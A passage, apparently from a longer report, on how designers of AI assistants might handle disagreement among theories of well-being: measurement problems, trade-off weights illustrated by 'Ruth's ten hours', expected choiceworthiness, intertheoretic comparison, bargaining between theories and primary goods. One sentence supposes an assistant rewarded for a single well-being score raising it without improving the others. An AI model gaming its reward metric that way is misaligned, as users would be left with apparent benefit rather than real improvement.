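All these figures come from people describing their own lives, and some people describe everything favourably. Margolis and colleagues measured this tendency, and it correlated at 0.49 with hedonic well-being and 0.48 with eudaimonia. Controlling for it would lower the correlation between the two from 0.62 to about 0.50. This may overcorrect, because someone whose life is going well can honestly give favourable answers.

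Objective-list theorists have a deeper complaint, which is that people can believe they have good friends and real achievements without having them. In *Measuring eudaimonic and non-eudaimonic goods in the pursuit of the good life* (2022), Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues say that eudaimonic well-being involves actually attaining human excellence, and they admit that it is hard to tell whether someone has attained wisdom. Their scale nevertheless relies on people's own ratings. The genius who changed her field but thinks little of her work would get a low score, while a complacent man who overrates his wisdom would get a high one. In both cases the error makes eudaimonia look closer to happiness than it is. Contented people who are modest about their achievements can produce the opposite error.

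Margolis and colleagues accept that a different list of goods might have given different results. The eudaimonia scale leaves out health and autonomy, because its designers thought these belonged on both of their lists, and moral goods, because they did not want to assume that these are good for the person who has them. Fletcher's list includes virtue and self-respect. Margolis and colleagues suggest asking well-informed acquaintances to judge whether someone has fulfilled their potential, though such ratings are expensive to collect.

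Self-reports are also imperfect tests of the other theories. People may not know whether their desires have been fulfilled, and they cannot report desires they would have only if better informed. Even for hedonism, asking people how they typically feel is a second-best method, because they have to remember and average their moods. Asking them several times a day how they feel at that moment avoids much of this problem.

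### Money, work, age and meaning

Income was for years the standard example of a divergence. Clark describes a 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who used answers from 450,000 Americans. People's ratings of their lives kept rising with income, but their daily feelings stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. Kahneman revised this conclusion in 2023, when he, Matthew Killingsworth and Barbara Mellers found that most people's feelings keep improving above that level and only the unhappiest people reach a plateau. In the samples of Margolis and colleagues, personal income was weakly related to every measure, with values from 0.12 for eudaimonia to 0.19 for desire fulfilment, except for the scale that includes wealth, where the value was 0.26.

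Feelings and judgements differ more clearly in studies of unemployment. In another study that Clark reviews, Knabe and colleagues (2010) asked people to rate how they had felt during each activity of the previous day. People with jobs were far more satisfied with their lives than unemployed people, but the two groups had a similar balance of good and bad feelings. Krueger and Mueller (2012) also found no difference in happiness or stress, but more sadness and pain among the unemployed. On this evidence, hedonists and life-satisfaction theorists could agree that unemployment is harmful but disagree about how harmful it is.

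Happiness and meaning also have somewhat different correlates. Clark reports that in an American survey by Baumeister and colleagues (2013), income was much more strongly related to happiness than to meaning, and self-rated health predicted happiness but not meaning. Keyes and colleagues found a similar difference between psychological and subjective well-being. Education correlated at 0.20 with psychological well-being but only 0.07 with subjective well-being, and older people had slightly higher subjective well-being but not higher psychological well-being. People with high psychological and low subjective well-being tended to be younger, better educated and more open to experience than those with the reverse combination. Keyes and colleagues suggest that striving to make the most of one's talents may reduce contentment somewhat.

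### From differences between people to changes in one person

A designer needs to know what happens to a user's well-being when an assistant changes something in their life. Nearly all the correlations above compare different people at one time, so even very high correlations don't show this. For example, speed and accuracy are correlated across typists because skilled typists tend to be better at both than beginners, but a typist who speeds up will usually make more mistakes.

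The same could be true of well-being. Suppose that people's pleasure and growth both depend on a sunny disposition, which raises the two equally, and on how they spend their free time, which raises one by as much as it lowers the other. If disposition contributes a variance of 9 to each score and free time a variance of 1, the correlation across people is (9 − 1) / (9 + 1), or 0.8. This is higher than most of the correlations Margolis and colleagues found between their five measures. Yet an assistant that can change only how people spend their free time would reduce their growth every time it increased their pleasure. Real activities rarely involve such a strict trade-off, and Ruth's lunches with her friend may well improve both. But the correlation of 0.8 doesn't show which activities improve both, as the lunches may, and which improve one while reducing the other, like the Italian verbs.

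Even a small difference between two measures can also matter a great deal. Clark credits Deaton with the example of income and consumption, which are highly correlated, though economists care a great deal about saving, the difference between them. An assistant rewarded for one well-being score could raise it without changing the others.

Designers could learn much more from a randomised trial, in which they offer a change to some users chosen at random and then compare them with the rest on feelings, life satisfaction, progress toward goals and eudaimonia. Margolis and colleagues similarly advise researchers who find a predictor of one type of well-being to check whether it predicts the others. Relief from depression is a promising change to test first, because depression is associated with lower scores on all five of their measures and plausibly lowers some of them by draining people's energy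 and keeping them from their friends and goals. Designers would still have to measure each outcome separately, since a treatment could lift someone's mood within weeks but take much longer to restore a friendship or a career.

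## Agreeing on goods but not on how to trade them off

Suppose a trial showed that an assistant's advice made users more cheerful but slowed their progress toward their goals. To judge whether the advice benefited them overall, a designer would need to know how much progress a given gain in cheerfulness is worth, which a list of shared goods does not specify.

Theorists can agree about well-being in three ways. They can agree that something is good for people. For example, supporters of all five of Taylor's mainstream theories agree that supportive relationships are. They can agree that one option is better than another, though perhaps for different reasons. An option dominates another if it is better on every theory. They can also agree on trade-off weights, which specify how much of one good is worth giving up for a unit of another.

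Agreeing on a list of goods is enough to rank two options when one dominates the other, meaning that it offers more of something on the list and no less of anything else. If a new train gets Ruth to her friend's house half an hour sooner for the same fare, every theorist would tell her to take it. But an hour she spends on Italian is an hour she can't spend with her friend, so most ways of filling her week involve giving something up. Lists seldom help with these trade-offs, and neither Fletcher's nor Taylor's includes weights. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, found that proposals for national well-being surveys were also "virtually silent" about weights. They warn that people who want a single figure then apply ad hoc weights, sometimes without saying so.

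### Dividing Ruth's ten hours

To see how much the weights matter, suppose that Ruth's crime series gives her only pleasure, her Italian course only achievement, and time with her friend only friendship. A hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective-list theorist could all accept these three goods but weight them differently. With invented numbers, the hedonist might give pleasure a weight of 0.7, achievement 0.1 and friendship 0.2, counting the last two for the enjoyment they lead to. The desire theorist might use 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the objective-list theorist 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

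Suppose also that each further hour on an activity is worth less than the one before. A simple way to express this is to score a plan by multiplying each weight by the natural logarithm of the hours and adding the results:

V = w₁ ln h₁ + w₂ ln h₂ + w₃ ln h₃

With this formula, going from one hour to two adds as much value as going from four to eight. A little extra time on an activity adds value at the rate w/h, its weight divided by the hours it already has. These rates are equal in the best plan, because otherwise Ruth could gain by moving time from one activity to another, so the hours are in proportion to the weights. The hedonist's ideal is seven hours of television, one of Italian and two with her friend, or 7/1/2. The desire theorist's is 3/3/4 and the list theorist's is 2/5/3. The average of the three plans is 4/3/3.

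The table shows how far each plan falls short of the best possible score, using each theorist's own weights.

| Plan (series/Italian/friend) | Hedonist's shortfall | Desire theorist's shortfall | List theorist's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7/1/2 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| 3/3/4 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 2/5/3 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 4/3/3 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

These shortfalls are easier to understand as lost time. Because each set of weights adds up to 1, cutting every activity by the same proportion has the same effect on all three scores. For the hedonist, a shortfall of 0.20 is as bad as losing 1.8 of the ten hours and spending the rest ideally. Under the averaged plan, the list theorist's shortfall is equivalent to losing 1.1 hours, and the desire theorist's to losing only 17 minutes. But if the list theorist is right and Ruth follows the hedonist's plan, the shortfall of 0.68 is as bad as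 losing 4.9 hours.

Dominance rules out some plans. For example, all three theorists would prefer 4/3/3 to a plan with eight hours for her friend and one for each of the other activities, even though they all value friendship. But dominance can't rank the three ideal plans or their weighted averages against each other, because switching from one to another is always worse by at least one theorist's weights. The 4/3/3 plan weights the theories equally, which is only one of several possible rules.

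The example probably exaggerates the conflict, because lunch with a friend is usually enjoyable as well as good for the friendship. The more goods an activity serves at once, the closer the theorists' plans will be.

### When every hour is as good as the first

The compromise works because of diminishing returns. A second hour of television adds 0.49 to Ruth's score under the hedonist's weights, but a seventh adds only 0.11, so the hedonist loses little by giving up the last few hours.

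Suppose an assistant could keep every hour as rewarding as the first, perhaps by always finding Ruth a series she hasn't tired of, a lesson at the right level, or something new to do with her friend. The score is then the hours multiplied by the weights. The hedonist gains 0.7 from every hour of television and at most 0.2 from any other hour, so the hedonist's ideal plan is ten hours of television. The desire theorist would have Ruth spend all ten hours with her friend, and the list theorist would have her spend them on Italian.

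The 4/3/3 plan now gives the hedonist 3.7 out of a possible 7, the desire theorist 3.3 out of 4, and the list theorist 3.2 out of 5. These shortfalls are as bad as losing 4.7, 1.8 and 3.6 hours respectively, compared with 1.8, 0.3 and 1.1 before. Mixing the activities also has no advantage over choosing a theory at random, because if Ruth gave a third of her time to each theorist's favourite plan, each theorist's score would be exactly the average of their scores for the three extreme plans. With diminishing returns, every theorist scored the mixed plan higher than that average.

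If Ruth had twenty hours and the logarithmic formula still held, the ideal proportions and the shortfalls would be the same, so more free time would not cause this problem by itself. The theorists disagree more when someone can keep increasing one good without diminishing returns.

The theorists also disagree more when a system searches harder for the best plan. An assistant that improves a badly organised week can often find changes that every theorist would welcome, such as the faster train. An assistant that compares thousands of plans soon runs out of such changes. After that, any change that improves the plan by one theorist's weights makes it worse by another's.

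### Why the best options differ most

A similar pattern appears when two qualities are merely correlated. Lewis (2014) observes in *Why the tails come apart* that very tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the best players are not the tallest. On a scatter plot, two correlated qualities usually form an ellipse, and because its ends are rounded, the point furthest to the right is not the highest.

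Lewis explains this with an imaginary society in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are unrelated. In it, ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, and about 500 are three above. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.) The ten will probably be close to average in conscientiousness. But a few of the 500 are likely to be two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and they will be richer than most or all of the ten.

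The same reasoning applies to choosing activities. Suppose, for illustration, that the effects of different activities on one person's pleasure and eudaimonia followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.62, the figure that Margolis and colleagues found across people. If an assistant picked the most pleasant of ten activities, that activity would on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for pleasure and 0.95 for eudaimonia. If it picked the most pleasant of a thousand, the figures would be 3.2 and 2.0, which is better on both measures. But the best of the thousand for eudaimonia would score about 3.2 on that measure, so a list theorist's shortfall would double from about 0.6 with ten activities to 1.2 with a thousand.

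This is a mild kind of divergence, and Lewis concludes from it only that the option that looks best is probably not the very best, but is still the most sensible choice when nobody knows which is better.

Scott Alexander suspects that moral theories can diverge much more sharply. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) begins with surveys in which Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives, Latin American countries when they report positive emotions, and African countries when they rate how meaningful their lives are. Alexander imagines two people who learned the word "happy" from clear cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. They agree that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea and might agree about nearly everything else, so they don't notice that their concepts differ slightly until someone asks them whether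 Finland is happier than Costa Rica.

Alexander doubts that an ellipse is the right picture for moral theories, because the best outcome according to one theory can be abominable according to another. He compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track for many stops and then run to opposite ends of the map. Passengers who get off before the lines split don't need to know which line they are on.

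Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) make a related argument about the long-term future in *No Easy Eutopia*. They accept that the main theories of well-being recommend similar things today, but point out that a civilisation able to design new kinds of minds could create "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss without real autonomy or growth. An objective-list theorist might think that this civilisation had lost almost everything of value. If it filled the world with friendship, striving and understanding instead, a hedonist might see an enormous waste of resources that could have supported more bliss.

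They also explain why agreement about ordinary life is weak evidence of agreement elsewhere. Philosophers tend to take a theory seriously only if it fits common intuitions about familiar cases, so the theories they consider agree on those cases but can still disagree about unfamiliar ones.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so that a very low value for one ruins the whole. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the factors average 0.5 but their product averages only about 0.03. The formula for Ruth's hours works the same way, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying. Multiplying helped the three theorists compromise there because they all included the same goods and none wanted any of them left out. But a happiness machine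 has no friends and achieves nothing, so a theorist who multiplies by friendship and achievement would rate its life very low, while those lacks would make no difference to a hedonist who counts only bliss.

A hedonist might welcome a companion app that its user enjoys more than any human company, while an objective list theorist might deny that the app provides any friendship at all.

### What people say they would give up

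Ruth's weights were made up, but economists have tried to estimate real ones by asking people to choose between hypothetical improvements in their lives. In a 2012 study, Benjamin and colleagues gave about 4,600 Americans such choices, using a list of 136 aspects of well-being. Family, health, security, moral values and freedom weighed at least as much as happiness and life satisfaction.

In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured trade-offs more precisely. They asked American online workers to rate aspects of their lives from 0 to 100, and then to choose between changes of one to eight points in those ratings. Someone who would rather have two more points of health than five more of excitement must value a point of health at least 2.5 times as much as a point of excitement. The main results come from 574,282 choices by 896 people, about 640 each, covering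 126 aspects.

Parents valued a point of their children's health about 67 times as much as a point of the average aspect. Other aspects of family well-being, financial security and health typically had weights 5 to 20 times the average. Life satisfaction had only about twice the average weight, and status was near the bottom. The figure of 67 may be imprecise because no single question could reveal a ratio above eight to one, so it depends on a statistical model and chains of comparisons.

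Benjamin and colleagues checked two other possible sources of error. A "point" might mean different things for different aspects, so they repeated the analysis using standard deviations and got almost the same ranking. People might also give answers that make them look good, but this could explain only about 15 per cent of the variation in the weights.

More basically, people's choices may not reveal what is good for them. Parents, for example, may put their children's health first for the children's sake and not their own. The researchers say they are measuring preferences, though they expect preferences and well-being to differ little in their surveys. A desire theorist could use most of the weights, perhaps after setting aside desires about other people. A hedonist would need to know how much each aspect improves people's feelings, and could say that people make a mistake when they give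 up more happiness for financial security than the security adds.

Even a desire theorist couldn't use the average weights for everyone. People differed much more within demographic groups than between them, so an assistant could infer little about Ruth's priorities from her age and sex. The standard questions about happiness and life satisfaction were among those whose weights varied least. Even so, someone one standard deviation above the typical person gave them 1.8 to 2.6 times the typical weight, or roughly three to seven times the weight given by someone one standard deviation below.

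An assistant could ask Ruth for her own weights, but it would need to ask carefully. When people rated how important each aspect was, their ratings rose in line with the logarithm of the weights their choices revealed. Treating ordinary importance ratings as weights would therefore greatly understate how much more people care about some things than others.

The weight people give to an aspect of well-being also depends on how much of it they already have. For many aspects, people with low levels valued an extra point more highly. This is some evidence of diminishing returns in ordinary life, although differences in taste complicate the comparison. In their earlier study, Benjamin and colleagues note that an index built from such weights tracks small changes in well-being but can rank only some of the larger ones. An AI system that considers lives very different from a person's present one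 therefore can't rely on the weights that person gave at the start.

### Agreeing on decisions without agreeing on a theory

People often act together without settling questions of this kind. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this "incompletely theorized agreement" in a 1995 article of that name. Judges can agree on how to decide a case without sharing a theory of law, and people can support protecting endangered species for very different reasons. Sunstein regards this as a strength because people who will never convert each other can still make decisions and respect each other's deepest commitments. He also describes the reverse, in which people accept an abstract principle such as equality but disagree about what it requires in a particular case.

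Every theorist would include Sunday lunch in Ruth's plan, which is the kind of agreement Sunstein praises. Agreement on a list of goods is often closer to the reverse, since people who all accept friendship and achievement as goods may still disagree about what Ruth should do on Tuesday evening.

Agreement without a theory is enough when an assistant only has to decide whether to do something and every theorist would say yes. It is also enough when the remaining disagreement makes little difference. The desire theorist would do better to accept the 4/3/3 plan than to spend an evening arguing over the equivalent of 17 minutes. If Ruth makes a new plan every week, she can also correct a poor split before it does her much harm.

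Agreement on which things are good is not enough when a designer has to write a formula for a system to maximise. A judge can leave the theory of law unsettled, but the designer has to give every good a weight, and leaving one out gives it a weight of zero. For a decision like Ruth's, the assistant could instead discard any plan that is worse than another on every theory and show her a few of the rest.

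## Weighing the theories by how likely each is to be true

After an assistant discards every plan that is worse than another on all the theories, several plans usually remain. A designer could choose between them by asking how likely each theory is to be true. People handle other kinds of uncertainty this way. For example, when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, they weigh the small nuisance of carrying it against the chance of getting soaked.

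To apply the same reasoning to well-being, the designer scores each option on each theory and multiplies each score by their credence in that theory (their degree of confidence in it, from 0 to 1). They then add up the results and pick the option with the highest total:

EV(a) = p₁V₁(a) + p₂V₂(a) + … + pₙVₙ(a)

Here V₁(a) is how good option a is for the person if the first theory is true, and p₁ is the credence in that theory. The credences add up to 1. The sum of the values, each weighted by the credence in its theory, is the option's expected prudential value.

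Philosophers developed this rule mainly for people who are unsure which moral theory is true, and they call it maximising expected choiceworthiness. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend it as the default whenever the sum is well defined. MacAskill and Ord intend it to cover uncertainty about a person's own good as well, as they explain in *Why Maximize Expected Choice Worthiness?*

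The rule is easy to apply to Ruth's ten hours if the three theorists' scores are on one scale. The weighted sum of three logarithmic scores is another logarithmic score, in which each good's weight is the average of its three original weights, weighted by credence. With equal credences, the averages are 0.4 for pleasure and 0.3 each for achievement and friendship, so the best plan is the 4/3/3 compromise. A designer could instead take credences from Bourget and Chalmers's survey of philosophers. Excluding the "other" answers, these are about 0.15 for hedonism, 0.22 for desire theory and 0.63 for an objective list. Ruth would then do best with about three hours of television, four of Italian and three with her friend.

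*Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on building several ethical theories into an AI agent's goals, similarly uses credences to stand for the share of a group that supports each theory. This may represent the group fairly, but it is a poor way to find out what is good for Ruth.

### The museum and the spa

In an example from the literature on moral uncertainty, someone has to choose between an afternoon at a museum and one at a spa. They are sure that pleasure is the only thing good for them, but not how to measure it. John Stuart Mill thought that "higher" pleasures, such as those of art, are worth more than bodily ones. Quantitative hedonists deny this, and the spa would be slightly more intensely pleasant. If p is the person's credence in Mill's view, the scores are:

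| Option | Mill's hedonism | Quantitative hedonism | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 10 | 4 | 4 + 6p |
| Spa | 2 | 5 | 5 − 3p |

The museum has the higher expected value if 4 + 6p is greater than 5 − 3p, which is true when p is more than 1/9. Even someone who is 85 per cent sure that Mill was wrong should go to the museum, because it is better by 8 if he was right and worse by only 1 if he wasn't.

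This result depends on the units chosen for each theory's scores. MacAskill and colleagues explain that many theories fix only the relative sizes of the differences between options. Multiplying all of such a theory's scores by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the theory. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit use different numbers for the same temperatures.

Suppose the person rescales each theory so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. The museum's expected value is now p and the spa's is 1 − p, so the museum is the better choice only if p is more than 1/2. If they instead divided Mill's original scores by 80 and left the others alone, p would have to be more than 10/11. Each theory ranks the two afternoons the same way on both scales, so when p is between 1/2 and 10/11, the choice of scale determines which afternoon has the higher expected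 value.

### Comparing value across theories

Moral theories are especially hard to put on one scale. A Kantian, for example, divides acts into those that satisfy the moral law and those that violate it, and does not say that murder is ten times as wrong as lying (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*). Theories of well-being are more alike because they are all about how good something is for a person. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, observe that comparisons are easier to justify between theories of a similar type. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, looks for classes of theories that share enough principles to be compared.

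One method is to find something that two theories value for the same reason and give it the same value on both. For example, suppose a designer has a credence of 0.5 in each of the views held by Ruth's hedonist and her list theorist. If each theorist's weights add up to 1, as before, the best plan is 4.5 hours of television, 3 of Italian and 2.5 with her friend. But both theorists value the crime series only for the pleasure it gives. If an hour of that pleasure is worth the same whichever theorist is right, the designer should multiply all the list theorist's weights by 3.5, which raises the weight of pleasure from 0.2 to the hedonist's 0.7. The best plan is then 3.1 hours of television, 4.1 of Italian and 2.8 with her friend.

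The list theorist gains influence by counting the same pleasure as the hedonist and then adding other goods. A hedonist might object that a theory shouldn't have more influence just because its supporters believe in more goods. The list theorist could reply that if those goods are real, Ruth has more to lose by missing them.

This method doesn't determine how much pleasure a friendship is worth. Two list theorists may agree on the value of an hour's pleasure but disagree about how many such hours equal a friendship, so the designer would need a credence in each possible answer. Desire theory is even harder to compare with hedonism. A pleasure that someone wants is good for them on both theories, but the designer has to convert the strength of a desire into an amount of pleasure.

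Some of these questions may have no exact answer. In *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, Horton and Ross criticise the leading rules because people who find an indeterminate theory plausible can't apply them. They propose that an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility on some permissible set of preferences. If several exchange rates between pleasure and friendship were permissible, an assistant could offer Ruth the best plan under each rate.

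MacAskill and colleagues suggest that every theory may place its options on a single universal scale. Critics doubt that anyone could find evidence about such a scale. For instance, two people might rank all possible lives and gambles in the same order but disagree about how much is at stake overall, and it is hard to see what evidence could show who is right. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, thinks that exchange rates between moral theories generally look arbitrary because the theories don't usually include them.

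### Rules that need no exchange rate

The simplest alternative is to act on the theory one finds most likely and ignore the rest. This rule takes no account of stakes, so someone with a credence of 0.51 in quantitative hedonism would choose the spa however much better the museum was on Mill's view. The rule's result also depends on how finely one divides the theories. Suppose a designer has a credence of 0.25 in hedonism, 0.15 in desire theory and 0.6 in objective-list theories, with the 0.6 split equally among six lists. Together the lists are more than twice as likely as hedonism, but each has a credence of only 0.1, so the designer would build the assistant that is best according to hedonism.

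*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) extends this approach to machines that plan under several moral theories. The people affected rank the theories by how much they believe them. A higher-ranked theory always takes priority, so a tiny gain on it outweighs any loss on a lower-ranked one. If two theories have the same rank, the machine uses a separate procedure to choose between plans.

Other rules keep the weighted sum but standardise the scores first. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large on every theory, which moved the museum's threshold to 1/2. But if the person could also spend the afternoon in a traffic jam, worth 0 on both original scales, the museum would score 1 on Mill's view and 0.8 on the other, while the spa would score 0.2 on Mill's view and 1 on the other. The threshold would then fall to 1/5, even though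 nobody would choose the traffic jam.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give each theory's scores the same variance, the average squared distance from the mean. They argue that this gives theories with equal credence equal influence. They calculate the variance over all possible options, so adding a traffic jam to the available options doesn't change it. But there are infinitely many possible options, so they must decide how much weight to give each kind, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy there is no obviously principled way to do that.

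Voting rules need even less information, because they use only each theory's ranking of the options. Under the Borda rule, an option's score on a theory is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it, and the chooser weights these scores by credence. With a credence of 0.4 in Mill's view, the spa beats the museum. Adding a second museum that is slightly worse than the first on both theories reverses this result. The first museum then scores 2 on Mill's view and 0 on the other, for a weighted total of 0.8, while the spa scores −2 and 2, for a total of 0.4.

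Gustafsson once defended acting on the favourite theory but now rejects that rule, along with the standardising and voting rules. Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories and is about to read an argument that will raise their credence in one of them to 0.6. They will then choose between a risky option, worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and a safe option, worth 4 on both. Under all these rules, they should take the risky option whichever theory gains credence. If the first theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the argument will favour it, so this plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average. The same is true of the second theory. Always taking the safe option is worth 4, so the rules lead to a plan that is worse on both theories.

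Gustafsson argues that a rule can avoid this problem only by comparing theories or by letting options that are no longer available affect the choice. The expected-value rule avoids it if the two scales are comparable, because the risky option then has an expected value of 3.4 and the safe one 4.

### Bargaining between theories

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) think a person torn between theories should look for a good compromise rather than the best gamble. They imagine that each theory has a representative who owns a share of the person's resources proportional to the person's credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or make mutually beneficial deals.

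For example, suppose Ruth's assistant has equal credence in hedonism and a list theory, so each theory's representative controls five of ten hours. An hour of her usual crime series is worth 1 to the hedonist's representative and 0 to the list theorist's, and these values are reversed for an hour of Italian verbs. If each representative spends their five hours on the activity they value, each gets 5. Now suppose an hour of Italian crime drama is worth 0.7 to each, because it is less fun than her usual series and less instructive than the verbs. Ten hours of it would give each 7, so they both accept.

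When several deals would benefit both sides, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a solution devised by the mathematician John Nash. The representatives choose the option a that gives the largest product of their gains over d, the outcome if they fail to agree:

(V₁(a) − V₁(d)) × (V₂(a) − V₂(d))

For ten hours of Italian drama, the product is (7 − 5) × (7 − 5) = 4, and no other plan has a higher one. Multiplying one theory's scores by ten would multiply every plan's product by ten and leave the choice unchanged, so the representatives don't need an exchange rate between the theories' scores.

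Bargaining and the expected-value rule lead to very different plans if every hour of an activity is as good as the first. With the original weights and equal credences, pleasure has the highest average weight, so under the expected-value rule Ruth would watch television for all ten hours. Under bargaining, each of the three representatives would spend their share on their favourite activity, so she would spend three hours and twenty minutes each on television, Italian and time with her friend. No other plan would be better for all three representatives.

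Kaczmarek and colleagues also show that dividing resources by credence can be disastrous. They imagine a flooding mine with ten giraffes in one shaft and twenty canaries in another. Someone unsure how much canaries matter could use half their bricks on each shaft, but all the animals would then die. Representatives who anticipate each other's choices would avoid this outcome. However, many choices, such as which of two jobs to take, involve nothing that can be divided.

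Kaczmarek and colleagues see the "problem of small worlds" as the main challenge for bargaining. The outcome can depend on how many decisions the representatives discuss at once. They may split a single evening, but if they bargain over a year, the hedonist's representative can give up evenings when Ruth is too tired to enjoy much in return for evenings when a new series comes out.

### Theories with very high stakes

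Comparing theories on one scale makes the expected-value rule sensitive to the stakes, sometimes too sensitive. Suppose someone considers an extreme version of Mill's view on which a museum visit is worth 100,000 and a spa visit 2. A credence of just over one in 100,000 in this view would be enough for the rule to favor the museum, even if they were otherwise certain that the spa was better.

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory reckless if, for any sure benefit and any probability, there is some larger benefit that would make the gamble better. They mention years of happy life as one such benefit, and someone reckless about these would give up a long and happy life for a one-in-a-billion chance of a sufficiently longer one. The same can happen when the uncertainty is about which theory is true. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a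 donor whose slight credence in a religion could lead them to fund saving souls instead of children's lives.

A designer could ignore any theory they consider very unlikely, but any cut-off would be arbitrary. Splitting a theory into several versions could also push every version below the cut-off. And even if each ignored theory is unlikely, the chance that at least one of them is true can be large.

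Another response is to put an upper limit on how good anything can be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is more natural for one person's good than for morality, because most goods bring a person diminishing returns. It is reasonable to prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a minuscule chance of any sum, however large. But saving a third person's life doesn't seem to matter less because one has already saved two. A hedonist might still deny that a person's thousandth year of bliss is worth less than the first.

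Standardising the scores or bargaining also limits the influence of an extreme theory. But if the museum really is far better than the spa on a theory that deserves some credence, these rules can leave out a good reason to go there.

### Reasons for and against hedging

Riedener (2015), in *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, defends the expected-value rule by deriving it from more basic principles. The work is mainly about moral value, but it also covers uncertainty about what is good for a being. Some of the principles are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for choices involving risk. Roughly, a person's ranking of options should be complete and consistent, very small changes in probability should not reverse a clear preference, and giving two options the same added chance of a third outcome should not change their order. Riedener adds a Pareto condition,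 which requires people to respect any ranking on which all the theories agree. Anyone whose ranking meets all these conditions ranks options by their expected value across theories.

This result gives the form of the rule but not the exchange rates between theories. The basic version assumes that all the theories are precisely comparable, and Riedener argues that some plausible ones may not be. A later version allows for this, but its ranking can be incomplete.

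Dietrich and Jabarian point out that the usual rule treats risk inconsistently. They imagine someone who has equal credence in two theories, and on both theories risk makes an option worse. One option has a guaranteed outcome whose value differs between the theories. The other is an even gamble between an outcome worth 4 on both theories and one worth 0 on both.

| Option | First theory | Second theory | Usual rule |
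|---|---|---|---|
| Certain outcome of disputed value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Even gamble between outcomes of agreed value | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both options offer an even chance of 4 or 0. The penalty for risk lowers the gamble's value on each theory from the average of 2 to 1. The rule keeps that penalty but adds none for the chance that the person has the wrong theory. Dietrich and Jabarian describe three other versions of the rule, one of which penalises both kinds of risk and so gives both options a value of 1. The four versions are guaranteed to agree only if the person is certain that a gamble is worth exactly the average of its outcomes, and Dietrich and Jabarian doubt that many people are.

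A designer who wanted to be cautious about getting well-being wrong might give Ruth more time with her friend, because her three theorists disagree less about how much friendship matters than about how much pleasure or achievement does.

Some philosophers think people shouldn't hedge between theories at all. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, accepts that it would be irrational for a man to sweeten his own cake from an unmarked bottle that might contain arsenic. But he argues that people needn't guard against views about value that they rightly reject. One of his cases is Bob, who is fairly sure that a colleague is wrong to think only love and the appreciation of beauty matter to a person's welfare. Weatherson also thinks people who hedge between moral theories care too much about doing whatever turns out to be right, and not enough about the particular things that make it right.

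This is little help to a designer who doesn't know which theory to reject. The designer is also choosing for other people, who would bear the consequences of a mistake.

### Acting like a pluralist

Pluralists about well-being believe that several things are good for people in themselves. A system that followed the expected-value rule with equal credences would plan Ruth's week exactly as a pluralist would if they gave pleasure a weight of 0.4 and achievement and friendship 0.3 each. This may seem odd if the designer thinks one of the three theories is true, because the system then acts on weights the designer believes are wrong.

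But it can be sensible to choose an option that is certainly not the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Frank Jackson's example of a doctor treating a patient with a minor skin complaint. One drug would give partial relief. Of two others, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but the doctor can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the first drug, even though she knows one of the others would work better. Ruth's compromise plan is reasonable for the same reason.

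A designer should still store the credences separately from the weights, not just the averages. If a good new argument for hedonism appeared, the system would then only need to raise its credence in hedonism, whereas a pluralist would have to reconsider how much each good is worth. If Ruth asks why Italian is in her plan, a pluralist could also tell her that achievement is good for her, but an uncertain system should say only that it may be.

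Many pluralists think that goods depend on each other, as worthwhile activity and strong desire do in Parfit's hybrid theory. A weighted sum of hedonism and a simple list theory would still count learning medieval Japanese history as somewhat good for Heathwood's bored student. To avoid that, the designer would have to give the hybrid theory its own credence.

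## Supplying means instead of ends through primary goods, resources and capabilities

To weigh theories of well-being by how likely they are to be true, a designer has to assign each a probability and usually also needs a way to convert between their measures of well-being. An assistant might need neither if it gave people things that are useful in almost any life and let them decide how to use those things. Suppose Ruth's assistant saves her an hour by taking over her weekly grocery order. A hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective-list theorist might each want her to spend the hour differently, but they could all agree that the hour is worth having.

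Political philosophers developed this strategy for governments, whose citizens disagree about religion and the good life but must share institutions. They were mostly asking what people owe each other as a matter of justice, so their answers don't always apply to an assistant with one user.

### Primary goods and equal resources

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls compared people's positions by their shares of "primary goods", which he thought any rational person would want more of, whatever else they wanted. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023), an account of how AI systems can benefit people, quotes his list as "rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth". Rawls also included self-respect, which he thought might be the most important.

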